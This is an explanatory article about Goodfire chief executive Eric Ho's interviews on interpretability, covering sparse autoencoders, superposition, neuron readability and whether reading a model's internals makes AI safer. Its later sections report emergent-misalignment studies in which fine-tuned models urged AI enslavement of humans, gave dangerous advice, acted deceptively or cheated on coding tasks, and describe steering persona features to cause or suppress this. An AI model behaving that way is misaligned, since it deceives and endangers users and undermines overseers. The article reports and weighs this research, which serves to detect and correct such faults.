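# Eric Ho's interviews on interpretability and Goodfire, 2024 to 2026

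## Eric Ho, Goodfire and the interviews

Eric Ho is the co-founder and chief executive of Goodfire, a San Francisco company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, the trained mathematical systems behind chatbots, image generators and most other modern AI. Researchers in this field, called mechanistic interpretability, try to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. In press interviews and podcasts since August 2024, Ho has argued that people can learn to read neural networks, that reading and editing them will make AI safer, and that a company outside the large AI laboratories should do this work.

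### From RippleMatch to Goodfire

Ho's earlier company, RippleMatch, used AI to match people with early-career jobs. According to Contrary Research, which publishes profiles of private companies, RippleMatch was founded in 2016, and Ho and Dan Balsam, the founding engineer, left in 2023 because both had come to see the risks of AI as the most pressing problem they could work on. Fast Company's *This startup wants to reprogram the mind of AI* puts Ho's departure in 2022. In December 2023, Ho argued in a post on LessWrong, an online forum where people have long discussed AI risk, that for-profit companies could grow faster than non-profits and so draw new money into safety work.

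The third founder, Tom McGrath, had started the interpretability team at Google DeepMind. He left Google in March 2024 for South Park Commons, a community for technologists deciding what to do next. He met Ho and Balsam after writing a document that matched many of their views. The three founded Goodfire in June 2024, with Ho as chief executive, Balsam as chief technology officer and McGrath as chief scientist.

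Ho came to the field as an entrepreneur, and most of the research he describes in interviews is other people's. He is open about this and usually names the researchers. He is listed with four others on a May 2025 research post about editing images. On technical points, his interviews show what Goodfire believes, and readers can check those beliefs against the papers.

Goodfire researches trained neural networks, sells tools based on that research, and works directly with clients on their models. Its first platform, Ember, went on sale in December 2024. It let programmers send text to an open-weight language model (one whose parameters anyone can download) and strengthen or weaken individual concepts inside the model. Contrary gives the price as $0.35 to $1.90 per million tokens (words or pieces of words). Silico, released in April 2026, is a tool for debugging models during training. Goodfire's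 *Build AI models the way you write software* describes an AI agent within Silico that plans and runs experiments on the customer's model. The company also studies scientific models, including the Arc Institute's DNA model Evo 2, hoping to find biology that the model has learned and people have not. Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Deng (2024), in *Goodfire raises $7M seed*, gives that purpose as advancing human understanding of advanced AI.

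Goodfire has announced three funding rounds, which come to $207 million.

| Date | Round | Lead investor | Other investors named |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Seed, $7 million | Lightspeed Venture Partners | Menlo Ventures, South Park Commons, Work-Bench, Juniper Ventures, Mythos Ventures, Bluebirds Capital |
| April 2025 | Series A, $50 million | Menlo Ventures | Lightspeed, Anthropic, B Capital, Work-Bench, Wing, South Park Commons |
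| February 2026 | Series B, $150 million | B Capital | Juniper Ventures, DFJ Growth, Salesforce Ventures, Menlo Ventures, Lightspeed, South Park Commons, Wing, Eric Schmidt |

Goodfire's last funding round valued it at $1.25 billion. In November 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI had explored buying the company for roughly four times that amount. The same month, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside groups that would assess OpenAI's models from inside OpenAI.

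### What Ho has said, and to whom

Five interviews have a clear date and occasion:

- August 2024: VentureBeat, on the seed round. Ho answered by email, and a short news article quotes one general statement and a three-step description of the product.
- April 2025: Fast Company, by Mark Sullivan, on the Series A. A news article with three direct quotations from Ho and some paraphrase.
- 8 July 2025: *Training Data*, the podcast of the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, with Sonya Huang and Roelof Botha. A conversation of 47 minutes, with a full transcript.
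- February 2026: Bloomberg, by Rebecca Torrence, on the Series B. A press interview.
- 30 April 2026: MIT Technology Review, by Will Douglas Heaven, on the launch of Silico. A news article with quotations.

Ho appeared on a second podcast, *The Neuron: AI Explained*, with Corey Noles and Grant Harvey. According to The Neuron, they discussed the idea that models "think in shapes", Goodfire's use of AI to interpret other AI, and what a network's internal geometry can reveal about hallucinations, the false statements that language models make with apparent confidence.

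These sources vary widely in quality. The VentureBeat article closely resembles the company's own publicity. Deng's announcement of the seed round has the same comparison with brain surgery, McKinsey survey figure, and praise from Nick Cammarata, who was then an outside researcher and later joined Goodfire. Emailed answers like these show the message the company had prepared, but not how Ho handles objections, since nobody was there to raise any.

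Sullivan's article in Fast Company is short but useful, because one of its three quotations goes against Ho's own interest. Ho says of intervening inside a model, "It remains crude and at a high level and not precise." He was a chief executive announcing $50 million for that technology, so he had little reason to say this unless he believed it.

The best-known line from the Bloomberg interview is Ho's remark that "what we're doing right now is quite reckless". PYMNTS's *Goodfire Raises $150 Million to Better Understand AI* reports it along with his question about how anyone can rely on something they do not understand. PYMNTS takes "we" to mean the technology industry, which is surely right. But without the interviewer's question, it is unclear how broadly Ho meant the criticism or whether he would have softened it if pressed.

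On *Training Data*, Botha did press Ho a little, asking whether people need to understand neural networks at all, since they made good use of medicines and simple propulsion long before they understood the chemistry and physics. Ho conceded a good deal in reply, and no press article records a similar concession. Huang's introduction credits Goodfire with steering AI with "increasingly surgical precision", but Ho says later in the episode that the company has not yet worked out how to make precise edits without side effects. Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net* is the page that carries the episode's summary and transcript. Where it differs from Ho's own words in this way, his words are the better evidence.

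The hosts were friendly, and they invest in technology companies for a living. Goodfire did not name Sequoia as an investor in any of its three announcements. Each list ends with unnamed investors ("several notable angels", "other notable investors", "others"), so Sequoia could have a small holding, but there is no public sign of one. When Ho closed with a bold prediction, Huang acknowledged the commercial setting by joking that it would come true just in time for Ho's next funding round.

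Some material that could be mistaken for Ho's comes from his colleagues, including the Latent Space podcast on Goodfire and The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, a long podcast about the company's plans with Balsam and McGrath. Their statements are evidence of what Goodfire thinks, and often better evidence than Ho's on technical matters. The funding announcements quote Ho, in the polished form usual for press releases.

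### Neurons, features and circuits

Ho assumes a fair amount of vocabulary. The smallest working part of a neural network is the neuron, which takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results together with one further number called a bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function *f*:

*a* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

A common choice of *f* replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive sums alone. Take a neuron with weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −3. For the inputs 3 and 1 the sum is 6 − 1 − 3, so the neuron outputs 2. For the inputs 1 and 1 the sum is −2, and it outputs 0. (The language-model neurons in Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, have a slightly richer structure: they multiply two such sums, one of which has first gone through *f*.)

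The weights and biases are the network's parameters. They hold what the network learned in training, and afterwards they stay the same whatever the user types. The neurons' outputs are called activations. They change with every input and reflect how the network is processing a particular sentence or picture. Anyone with a copy of the model can see both, but making sense of them is difficult. R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that Goodfire has studied, has 671 billion parameters, too many to understand by reading them one at a time.

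Researchers therefore look for larger units, called features. A feature is a pattern of activations that stands for one concept, such as dragon wings or sarcasm. Researchers usually treat it as a direction. They write the activations of one layer as a list of numbers *h* and the feature as a second list *d* of the same length, then multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. The larger the total, the more strongly the concept is present. Because *d* can have many non-zero entries, a single feature may spread across many neurons, and a single neuron may take part in many features.

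Ho blurs this distinction in his interviews. He told VentureBeat that Goodfire's tools show which neurons correspond to which concepts, and on *Training Data* he used "neuron" both for the units of the original network and for the cleaner units that a second, interpreting network extracts from it, which are features in the terms used above. The difference has become an issue at Goodfire, where Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* in October 2026 that most neurons are understandable without a second network to untangle them.

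A circuit is a set of features and the connections through which some of them activate others. Ho's example comes from early work at OpenAI on a network that recognises images, in which detectors for car windows, car bodies and wheels together activate a detector for cars. Ho describes circuits as features that fire together, but this leaves out the connections, which are the explanatory part. The window and wheel detectors might fire together only because windows and wheels appear in the same photographs. To show a circuit, a researcher has to trace the weights from the wheel detector to the car detector and show that one feeds the other.

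### Outside and inside methods

Ho's arguments rely throughout on a contrast between black-box and white-box methods. A black-box method tests or changes a model using only its inputs, outputs and training data. Developers test a model on sets of questions, called evaluations or "evals", to see how it performs. To change its behavior, they rewrite the prompt or fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data.

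Fine-tuning belongs in that list, even though it alters the parameters, because the developer chooses only the examples. An algorithm works out the changes to the parameters, and nobody needs to look at what those changes do inside the network. A white-box method, by contrast, uses the activations or weights themselves, either to find out why a model gave an answer or to change the answer.

On *Training Data* Ho compared the two approaches to two ways of studying a new drug. A clinical trial shows how patients respond, while biochemistry shows how the body processes the drug and how the drug interacts with other molecules. Drug companies want both kinds of evidence. Ho does not suggest that developers should give up evaluations, but he complains that they mostly ignore the evidence available inside their models. His argument is modest, and it is a good one if the readings from inside are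 accurate. A false reading could be worse than none if it persuaded a developer to trust a model that had merely done well on tests.

### Growing and designing

Behind the talk of methods lies a picture of how people make AI. Today, Ho told Huang and Botha, developers grow a model from a seed and it becomes a giant tree, "all wild and crazy". They supply data, and an algorithm called gradient descent adjusts every parameter a little at a time, in whichever direction reduces the model's errors. Nobody writes the resulting mechanisms and nobody quite knows what they will be. Elsewhere in the conversation Ho compared the process to witchcraft: throw in the data, whisper the incantation of gradient descent, and something comes out that turns out to care about animals. (Huang had just mentioned a Claude model with a marked concern for animal welfare.)

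Ho's alternative is to grow models like bonsai. No one is going to "hand-prune every single weight", he said, but the grower would know how each piece of training data affects what the network learns, and would shape it at every stage of training. Botha asked whether Goodfire intended something like shaping a body through exercise or something like altering its DNA. Ho said both, since bonsai growers also cut branches off. He added that it remained to be seen whether the most effective tool would be a direct change to the weights or some other way of shaping the model.

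Botha's earlier question about technologies that worked before anyone understood them challenges this argument, and Ho answered it with the example of the steam engine. Engineers made boilers bigger and pressures higher without a theory of heat, and some of the engines blew up. Thermodynamics later made them safer and better, but Ho pointed out that the steam engine had already started the Industrial Revolution by then. The analogy therefore supports the claim that understanding will improve AI, but not the stronger claim that AI must be understood before it can transform an economy. Ho accepts this, saying that developers can get "really, really far" with black boxes, though they cannot design a model intentionally that way.

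Ho put more emphasis on design over time. In 2024 he compared the work to surgery, which meant mapping the brain of an existing model, finding the part responsible for a fault, and removing or strengthening it. By April 2025 he was telling Fast Company about bringing "a little bit of the engineering back to neural networks", and in Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* he spoke of making networks easy to "understand, design, and fix". The bonsai comparison followed that July. In Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, the Series B announcement of February 2026, Ho says he aims to "design intelligence rather than stumbling into it", and the company says it has begun to put more of its effort into training.

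That is a much larger ambition than the one Ho started with, because predicting what a given piece of training data will do to a model requires a theory of how models develop during training, while editing a finished model requires a good map of that one model.

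## How much of a neural network Ho says can be read

On Sequoia Capital's podcast, Huang asked Ho whether anyone could deeply understand a large language model. Ho admitted to being "very biased" but said it was "very, very possible". His main reason was that AI researchers start with all the data they need, whereas neuroscientists struggle to get any signal from a single living neuron. He gave a short history of the field to explain how researchers make sense of that data.

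### From circuits to superposition

Ho starts his history of interpretability at OpenAI, where Chris Olah, Cammarata and others published a series of articles on image-recognition networks. From the series he took the ideas of features, circuits and universality, which is the claim that similar circuits develop in different networks. He suggested that brains and artificial networks may even arrive at the same solutions. If universality holds, reading each new network takes less work, because researchers can use what they learned from earlier ones.

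The obstacle was superposition, in which a network is thought to store more concepts than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. Ho compared a network to a compression algorithm that squeezes the whole internet into a relatively small number of parameters.

A small example shows how this could work. Suppose a layer outputs only two numbers, but the network needs to represent three concepts. It can give each concept a direction of length 1, with the three directions 120 degrees apart:

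*d*₁ = (1, 0), *d*₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), *d*₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Multiplying the layer's output by each direction, as before, gives a reading for each concept. Multiplying a direction by itself gives 1, and multiplying it by either of the others gives −0.5. When only the first concept is present, the output is (1, 0) and the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Replacing negative readings with zero leaves 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. But the first neuron's output is −0.5 for both the second and third concepts, so that neuron alone can't distinguish them. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

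The scheme breaks down when concepts occur together. If the first two are both present, the output is (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the right concepts appear at half strength. If all three are present, they cancel and every reading is zero. Superposition therefore works only if few concepts are active at a time. That is plausible for language, since any given concept, such as dragons or tax law, is absent from most sentences. Real layers also have thousands of dimensions, which leave room for a great many directions with much smaller overlaps.

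### The interpreter model

To undo superposition, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, on the activations of the first. Ho calls it an interpreter model. He credits Lee Sharkey's group at Apollo Research, a safety lab, with pioneering the method for language models, and Anthropic with popularising it. Sharkey has since joined Goodfire. Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* (2025) sets out the two steps, encoding and reconstruction:

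*f* = σ(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁)

*x̂* = *W*₂*f* + *b*₂

Here *x* is the list of activations, *f* is a longer list of feature strengths, and *x̂* is the autoencoder's attempt to rebuild *x* from those features. In the standard version, σ replaces negative values with zero. Training adjusts the weights *W* and biases *b* to make this loss small:

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(|*f*₁| + |*f*₂| + … + |*f*ₘ|)

The squared error penalizes bad reconstructions, the second term penalizes using many features, and λ sets the weight of the second penalty. In the example above, an autoencoder with three features could learn exactly *d*₁, *d*₂ and *d*₃ and rebuild any single concept perfectly. For Evo 2, Goodfire used a variant that replaces the second penalty with a fixed limit. It keeps only the *kB* largest feature values across a batch of *B* inputs, so a complicated input can use more features than a simple one.

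Botha asked whether this success meant that superposition had never been real. "I think it means it was real," Ho answered. He agreed with Botha that the original model stays tangled and that only the interpreter model has clean units. How well the method works therefore depends on how closely the interpreter model matches the original.

The features are not labelled. In auto-interpretability, which Ho credits to Cammarata's work at OpenAI, a language model reasons about what each feature represents, typically from passages that activate it strongly. Ho used this to answer Botha's worry that interpretability would be a labour of Sisyphus because models will keep getting more complex. Ho said that better models are also better at analysis, so the tools should improve along with the models they study. This is a good argument about labelling, but a better labelling model cannot correct a feature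 that the autoencoder got wrong.

### What the share explained leaves out

Ho also proposed a way to measure progress. "We can explain some percentage of the network by reconstructing it," he said, and researchers can then "hill climb on that metric", meaning keep raising it. A common version is

share explained = 1 − (total squared error ÷ total squared distance of the activations from their average)

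A perfect copy scores 1, but the neurons' own outputs are already a perfect copy, so finding meaningful features depends on the penalty, which favors low total feature strength. Suppose a model represents "red" and "triangle" along two perpendicular directions, and its training data is full of red triangles. Two separate features of strength 1 incur a penalty of 2λ. A single "red triangle" feature, pointing halfway between them with strength 1.41, rebuilds the same activations with a penalty of 1.41λ. The penalty therefore favors the merged feature even though the model represents the concepts separately, and the share explained is the same either way.

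The unexplained remainder can also matter a great deal, because a model can lose a lot of ability from what looks like a small error. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing one layer's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction usually makes a language model as bad at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's interpretability team, broadly agreed in a reply but warned that the conversion into computing power is hard to do well. The ratio is rough and applies to the autoencoders of 2024.

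### What Goodfire found in R1 and Evo 2

Ho told Botha and Huang that the techniques "scale really nicely" and gave DeepSeek's R1 as his example. For *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* (2025), Goodfire trained two autoencoders on R1's activations, one with general reasoning problems and one with mathematics. The "l37" in the title of their download page, *DeepSeek R1 SAE l37*, apparently refers to layer 37, so the work covers a single layer of a very deep model.

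The team found features for behaviours typical of reasoning models, such as backtracking, in which the model drops one line of thought and tries another. It also tested the effects of some features, and found that strengthening a "division" feature while R1 worked on 1024 times 2 could make it divide instead of multiply. This is better evidence than a good reconstruction, because it shows that the feature affects what the model does.

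Surprisingly, intervening on R1's features had no effect until the model had written a stock opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". Goodfire guesses that R1 treats this phrase as part of the user's prompt. Another surprise was that pushing some features too far made R1 return to its original behaviour, whereas other models become fixated on the concept and then incoherent.

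Goodfire has since prepared the same technique for a larger model, the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 Thinking. *Interpretability Infra at Frontier Scale* describes how the company collected 3 billion activations from it overnight. So Ho was right that researchers can apply the tool to very large models, but this doesn't show how much of such a model they can then read. In the R1 post, Goodfire shows a handful of selected features, gives no figure for the share explained, and says that autoencoders do not "solve the overarching problem of mechanistic interpretability".

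Evo 2, a model that predicts the next nucleotide (one of the four chemical letters of DNA), allows a stricter check. Few people can judge raw DNA by eye, but researchers can compare the model's features with genome annotations that biologists have built up over decades. Ho is one of seven people credited on the study. The team worked mainly on layer 26 of 32 in the smaller version of Evo 2. Half of the genome data they used came from bacteria and similar organisms, and half from organisms with more complex cells.

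It found features for protein-coding DNA, RNA molecules that help build proteins, common shapes that proteins fold into, and DNA left behind by viruses. In one region of the *E. coli* genome, the features matched known RNA genes and the predicted structure of a known protein.

All of this biology was already known, and the Evo 2 study reports no new biological concept. The researchers labelled features by starting from a known concept and looking for features that matched it, as the blog post *Contrastive feature search* explains. This is a sensible way to validate the tool, but it cannot find a concept that nobody has thought of. Ho said on the podcast that the remaining features might be new biological concepts, or "might just be ways that the model is computing and thinking".

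Later work gives the method moderate support. In *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), autoencoder features from Evo 2 were easier to interpret than the model's raw activations on 42 of 55 genomic concepts.

### "Partial mapping" and the 2028 prediction

In her introduction to the episode, Huang credited Ho's team with "successfully disentangled" superposition. When she later asked whether the network's mind was therefore already mapped, Ho called it "a partial mapping" and said the technique had "all sorts of flaws". But he had encouraged the stronger reading by listing "mostly resolving superposition" among the field's achievements.

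Huang's last question was whether researchers would ever confidently understand a network's features, circuits and weights, and in what year. "In 2028 we're gonna figure it all out," Ho said, and invited the hosts to hold him to it. Just before that, he had said that the answer might not take the form of features and circuits, and that the field might first need a "reconceptualization", with a deeper idea of a model's basic units of computation. It is odd to predict a year for a discovery whose form is still unknown, and Ho did not say what would count as having figured it all out.

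Ho was more careful in *On Optimism for Interpretability*, an essay Goodfire published on 17 July 2025, nine days after the podcast. He gives no year, calls the timeline uncertain and writes that "success is not guaranteed". He says nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour people can eventually explain. He is optimistic because researchers have access to models, their methods improve with computing power, and the field is young, with by his guess fewer than 150 full-time researchers. He also cites evidence of orderly structure inside models, such as Goodfire's finding that Evo 2's activations reveal a species' place on the tree of life. The essay is the better guide to what Ho believes, since he had time to choose his words and several colleagues commented on drafts.

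Other specialists were already less hopeful. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda that same month, reports that Nanda had given up hope of fully reverse-engineering AI models. He now aimed for something like picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time, and using other safety methods to fill the gaps.

### Google DeepMind's change of course

Nanda's team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. In March 2025, four months before Ho's podcast, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from that team reported disappointing results from using them to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt that differed from the training examples. Detectors built on autoencoder features did worse than linear probes, which are single directions that researchers fit directly to labelled examples. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) similarly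 found that simple methods could match the autoencoders on a wider set of tasks. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers add that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to usefulness, which counts directly against the metric Ho wanted to keep raising.

A tool can describe a model accurately and still do worse than other methods in a comparison like this, so these results do not show that the features are wrong. But the DeepMind team had predicted that detectors built from meaningful features would work better on unfamiliar prompts, and they mostly did not.

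In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had turned from complete reverse-engineering to practical safety problems. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says that near-complete reverse-engineering still feels "far out of reach" and that autoencoders' errors show no sign of going away. The team still considers autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody was looking for, such as a model's internal record of which people and places it has facts about. It does not rule out that more ambitious work will eventually succeed. One critic replied that nobody could have planned Newton's or Darwin's breakthroughs by aiming for a practical result within ten years. The team accepts that part of the field should keep doing curiosity-driven work, which leaves room for a company like Goodfire.

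### The return to neurons

The next people to challenge Ho's account think networks are easier to read than he had said. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues showed in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's ordinary neurons are as sparse a set of units as autoencoder features. In October, Cammarata went much further and argued that he and the rest of the field had misread the evidence for superposition.

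Cammarata's essay goes back to the circuit that introduced superposition in the OpenAI articles, in which a car feature seemed to spread across unrelated dog neurons. The articles described this as a way of storing the car feature for later layers to recover. Cammarata now says no later neuron reads that combination. He also retrained the old image network, InceptionV1, with ordinary improvements to its architecture but the same size and training data. Its last layer had seemed almost impossible to interpret, but after the retraining 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

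In the three-concept example, a network without enough room combines unrelated concepts. Cammarata thinks it combines related ones instead, so a small network has one neuron for all cars and a large network has several for different kinds. He says most apparent mixtures come from neurons that, during training, begin to respond to things linked to what they already detected. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

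For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and gives these estimates:

| What the neuron does | Share |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | about 90% |
| Two related jobs | about 7% |
| Not yet understood | about 2–4% |

Cammarata's 2023 project at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Better tools and newer models explain part of the increase since then, but part also comes from how a "job" is defined. He says the figures depend on how one counts weak activations and related meanings, and that readers should not rely on them too heavily.

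Tigges and colleagues, the Goodfire team that includes Cammarata, followed in November with measurements on another Qwen model. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%, though Bushnaq's warning about small-looking errors applies here too. Given a written description of a neuron, another model could tell passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy. A harder test involved guessing a neuron's strong activations word by word from its description. Using those guesses in place of the real values undid 73% of the recoverable damage from switching the neuron off. The team says some neurons really are polysemantic.

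Support also came from outside the company. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), who worked in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, examined both what activates each neuron and what it adds to a model's output. One neuron in a Llama model responds to questions about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and to questions about the author of a Gospel, and in both cases it adds "John". In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. This finding is narrower than Cammarata's, because a neuron could still add different things on different occasions. Their second post, *Part 2*, found that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained for the job, much as DeepMind had found for autoencoders.

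Three researchers objected to Cammarata's essay, according to a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting in *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch and said it does not make the underlying problems any easier. Potts had written as an insider about the field's critics in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), for a meeting that Goodfire helped to organise. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Nanda found the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture.

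The measurements that Goodfire and the Anthropic fellows published in November weaken the charge that Ho's claim is a hunch more than they weaken Hilton's objection. Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because researchers can know what most neurons respond to without knowing how millions of them together produce an answer. Cammarata himself says it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. The results may also depend on the texts the researchers chose. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous writer testingthewaters (2026) asked for tests on gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns new to the model, where people most need to know what a model is doing.

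In 2025 Ho told Botha that neurons are scrambled and need a second model to unscramble them. This was the standard view, and Anthropic (2023) had written that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". If Cammarata is right, that explanation was mostly wrong for neurons, and the share an autoencoder reconstructs was the wrong thing to maximise. But Ho's broader claim, that people can learn to read networks, would be stronger.

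His proviso about new basic units has held up best. Neurons are only part of a language model. Attention moves information between words, and the residual stream, a running total, carries results from layer to layer. On The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's Dan Balsam described features that take up several dimensions instead of one direction, with a rabbit's ears in one place and its face in another. He expects to need different tools for neurons, attention and the residual stream. Ho's company has not settled on what the basic units are, with little more than a year left before 2028.

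## Why Ho thinks reading and editing models makes AI safer

Ho's argument about safety does not depend on a complete map of a model. Huang opened the podcast by asking whether people can ever trust generative AI while it remains a black box. Ho asked the hosts to imagine AI a few years from now, running a power grid or making large investment decisions. Developers would judge such a system by its test results and track record, which cover only situations that have already come up. Looking inside the model would add evidence about how it will behave in a much wider range of situations, and developers could then correct the faults they found. However, Ho has better evidence that developers can find faults this way than that they can correct them.

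### What tests miss

Ho gave no figures for the limits of testing, but simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose a model fails once in 10,000 cases and a developer runs 1,000 independent tests on cases of the same kind. The chance that every test comes back clean is

(1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905

Testing would miss the failure about 90% of the time. The developer would need about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A model that handles a million cases a day would fail this way about 100 times.

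Developers can run 30,000 automated tests, so rare failures alone don't justify examining a model's internals. A stronger reason is that a model may face situations unlike those in its tests. If a failure occurs only in those situations, running more of the same kinds of tests won't reveal it.

Interpretability only partly avoids this problem. Activations exist only while a model processes an input, so a mechanism triggered by a rare input may not show up in them until the model receives that input. Looking inside the model helps when a sign of the fault appears before the bad behaviour does.

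### Medicines and steam engines

Ho's comparison with drug development supports using both kinds of evidence, but in medicine the trial results decide whether a drug works. Many drugs act on their target as chemists intended and still fail in patients because of other effects in the body that nobody had modelled. Some drugs, such as aspirin, work for decades before anyone knows why. An explanation of a model's internals could likewise be correct but incomplete, and so predict the model's behaviour poorly.

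Botha's objection that people made good use of medicines and engines before they understood them is therefore serious. Ho also gets the history wrong in his reply about exploding boilers. He put the invention of the steam engine in the early 17th century, but practical engines date from the early 18th, and thermodynamics from the 19th. Engineers spent about a hundred years improving engines by trial and error, which fits Botha's point better than Ho's.

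Ho's better answer is that there won't be time for a century of trial and error with AI, because he expects it to soon be "everywhere running mission critical parts of our society". A fault in a widely used model is present in every copy at once and may go unnoticed for some time, whereas a burst boiler is obvious and injures the people near it.

### The insecure-code experiment

Ho's main example against fine-tuning is a 2025 study by Betley and colleagues in Owain Evans's research group. According to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, the team fine-tuned GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on 6,000 examples of code with security holes and no warning to the user. When asked questions unrelated to code, the models then wrote that AI should enslave humans, gave dangerous advice and behaved deceptively. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

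Kowatek's *Researchers puzzled by AI that praises Nazis after training on insecure code* reports that after this training, GPT-4o behaved badly in about 20% of its answers to non-coding questions. The researchers chose questions that left room for bad behaviour, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, so the rate would probably be lower in everyday use.

Ho found the result surprising because "it's just insecure code". He did not mention a control version of the training data, in which the user asks for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching or testing a security scanner. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) explains that the assistant's answers were identical in both versions, but the teaching version produced no misalignment. So the code alone did not cause the misalignment. The model apparently learned from the example of an assistant that gives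 people dangerous code they never asked for.

This control supports Ho's argument, because a developer who checked only the answers in the training data could not have told the harmful set from the harmless one. But the researchers discovered emergent misalignment with a black-box method, by asking the model questions and reading its replies. Their experiment shows that fine-tuning can have unintended effects, but not that developers must look inside a model to notice them.

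### What researchers found inside the misaligned models

Ho offered Botha a guess about the cause: models may have some understanding of right and wrong, and strengthening the wrong may bring other bad behaviour with it. A few weeks earlier, an OpenAI team had published evidence for something similar in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025). The team trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o. They ran the model on the same prompts before and after fine-tuning, and ranked the autoencoder's 2.1 million features by how much their activation had risen. They then steered the model by strengthening or weakening each of the top 1,000 features, one at a time.

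Ten features had the strongest effect on misalignment. The most powerful, which the team named "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the ordinary GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it suppressed misbehaviour in the misaligned versions. The team suggests that a model learns many characters, including villains, from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad answers would then strengthen the villains, because they are likely to give such answers, and the model would take on the rest of their behaviour too.

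The same paper has the best evidence for Ho's claim that looking inside a model adds something to testing. When the team mixed good and bad training data, the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active with only 5% bad data, while the score on the misalignment test was still 0%. Misalignment appeared in the test at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. The feature also became more active in a model the team trained to cheat on programming tasks. That model also scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but it was more deceptive on other tests.

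Wang and colleagues are cautious about how widely their findings apply. They already knew what misbehaviour they were looking for, an automatic grader could spot it easily, and the fine-tuning was brief. An auditor looking for an unknown fault after months of training would have none of these advantages.

The repair also did not involve examining the model's internals. Fine-tuning the misaligned model on 120 examples of secure code lowered its misalignment score to 0.1%, and fine-tuning it on 120 examples of correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, lowered the score to 0.5%. A small amount of further fine-tuning was therefore an effective remedy in the case Ho uses as his main example of the danger of fine-tuning.

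Researchers have since disagreed about the cause. Giordani argues that fine-tuning erodes a model's earlier safety training, and shows that the misaligned model and the original, unaligned model give similar probabilities to a harmful answer. But Wang and colleagues found just as much misalignment after fine-tuning a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so that loss cannot be the whole explanation. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) supports the persona account with evidence from four open-weight models. Steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and returned misaligned models to nearly normal behavior. The researchers also traced the features to web documents, and found stories about villains and domination.

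Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the persona account in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They used the model's activations before fine-tuning to measure how close each test question was to the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning, closer questions tended to get more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 settings. (−1 would mean that distance predicted the order perfectly.) Misalignment fell by about half on average when they rewrote the training data from advice into code, or from code into advice, while keeping the content the same.

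Li and colleagues also tested whether an edit that repairs one model works on another. They took the direction in activation space that marks misalignment in a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice. This increased misalignment, but removing the medical model's own direction reduced it. An edit that works on one model can therefore have the opposite effect on another, even when both started from the same model and seem to have the same fault.

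These findings count against a single "evil" switch, but they support Ho's broader argument because Li and colleagues also looked inside the model, using its activations to make their forecasts. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found, in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, that a model's activations before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. Such forecasts could give developers a warning before they train a model, which Ho says black-box methods fail to do.

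### Auditing and model diffing

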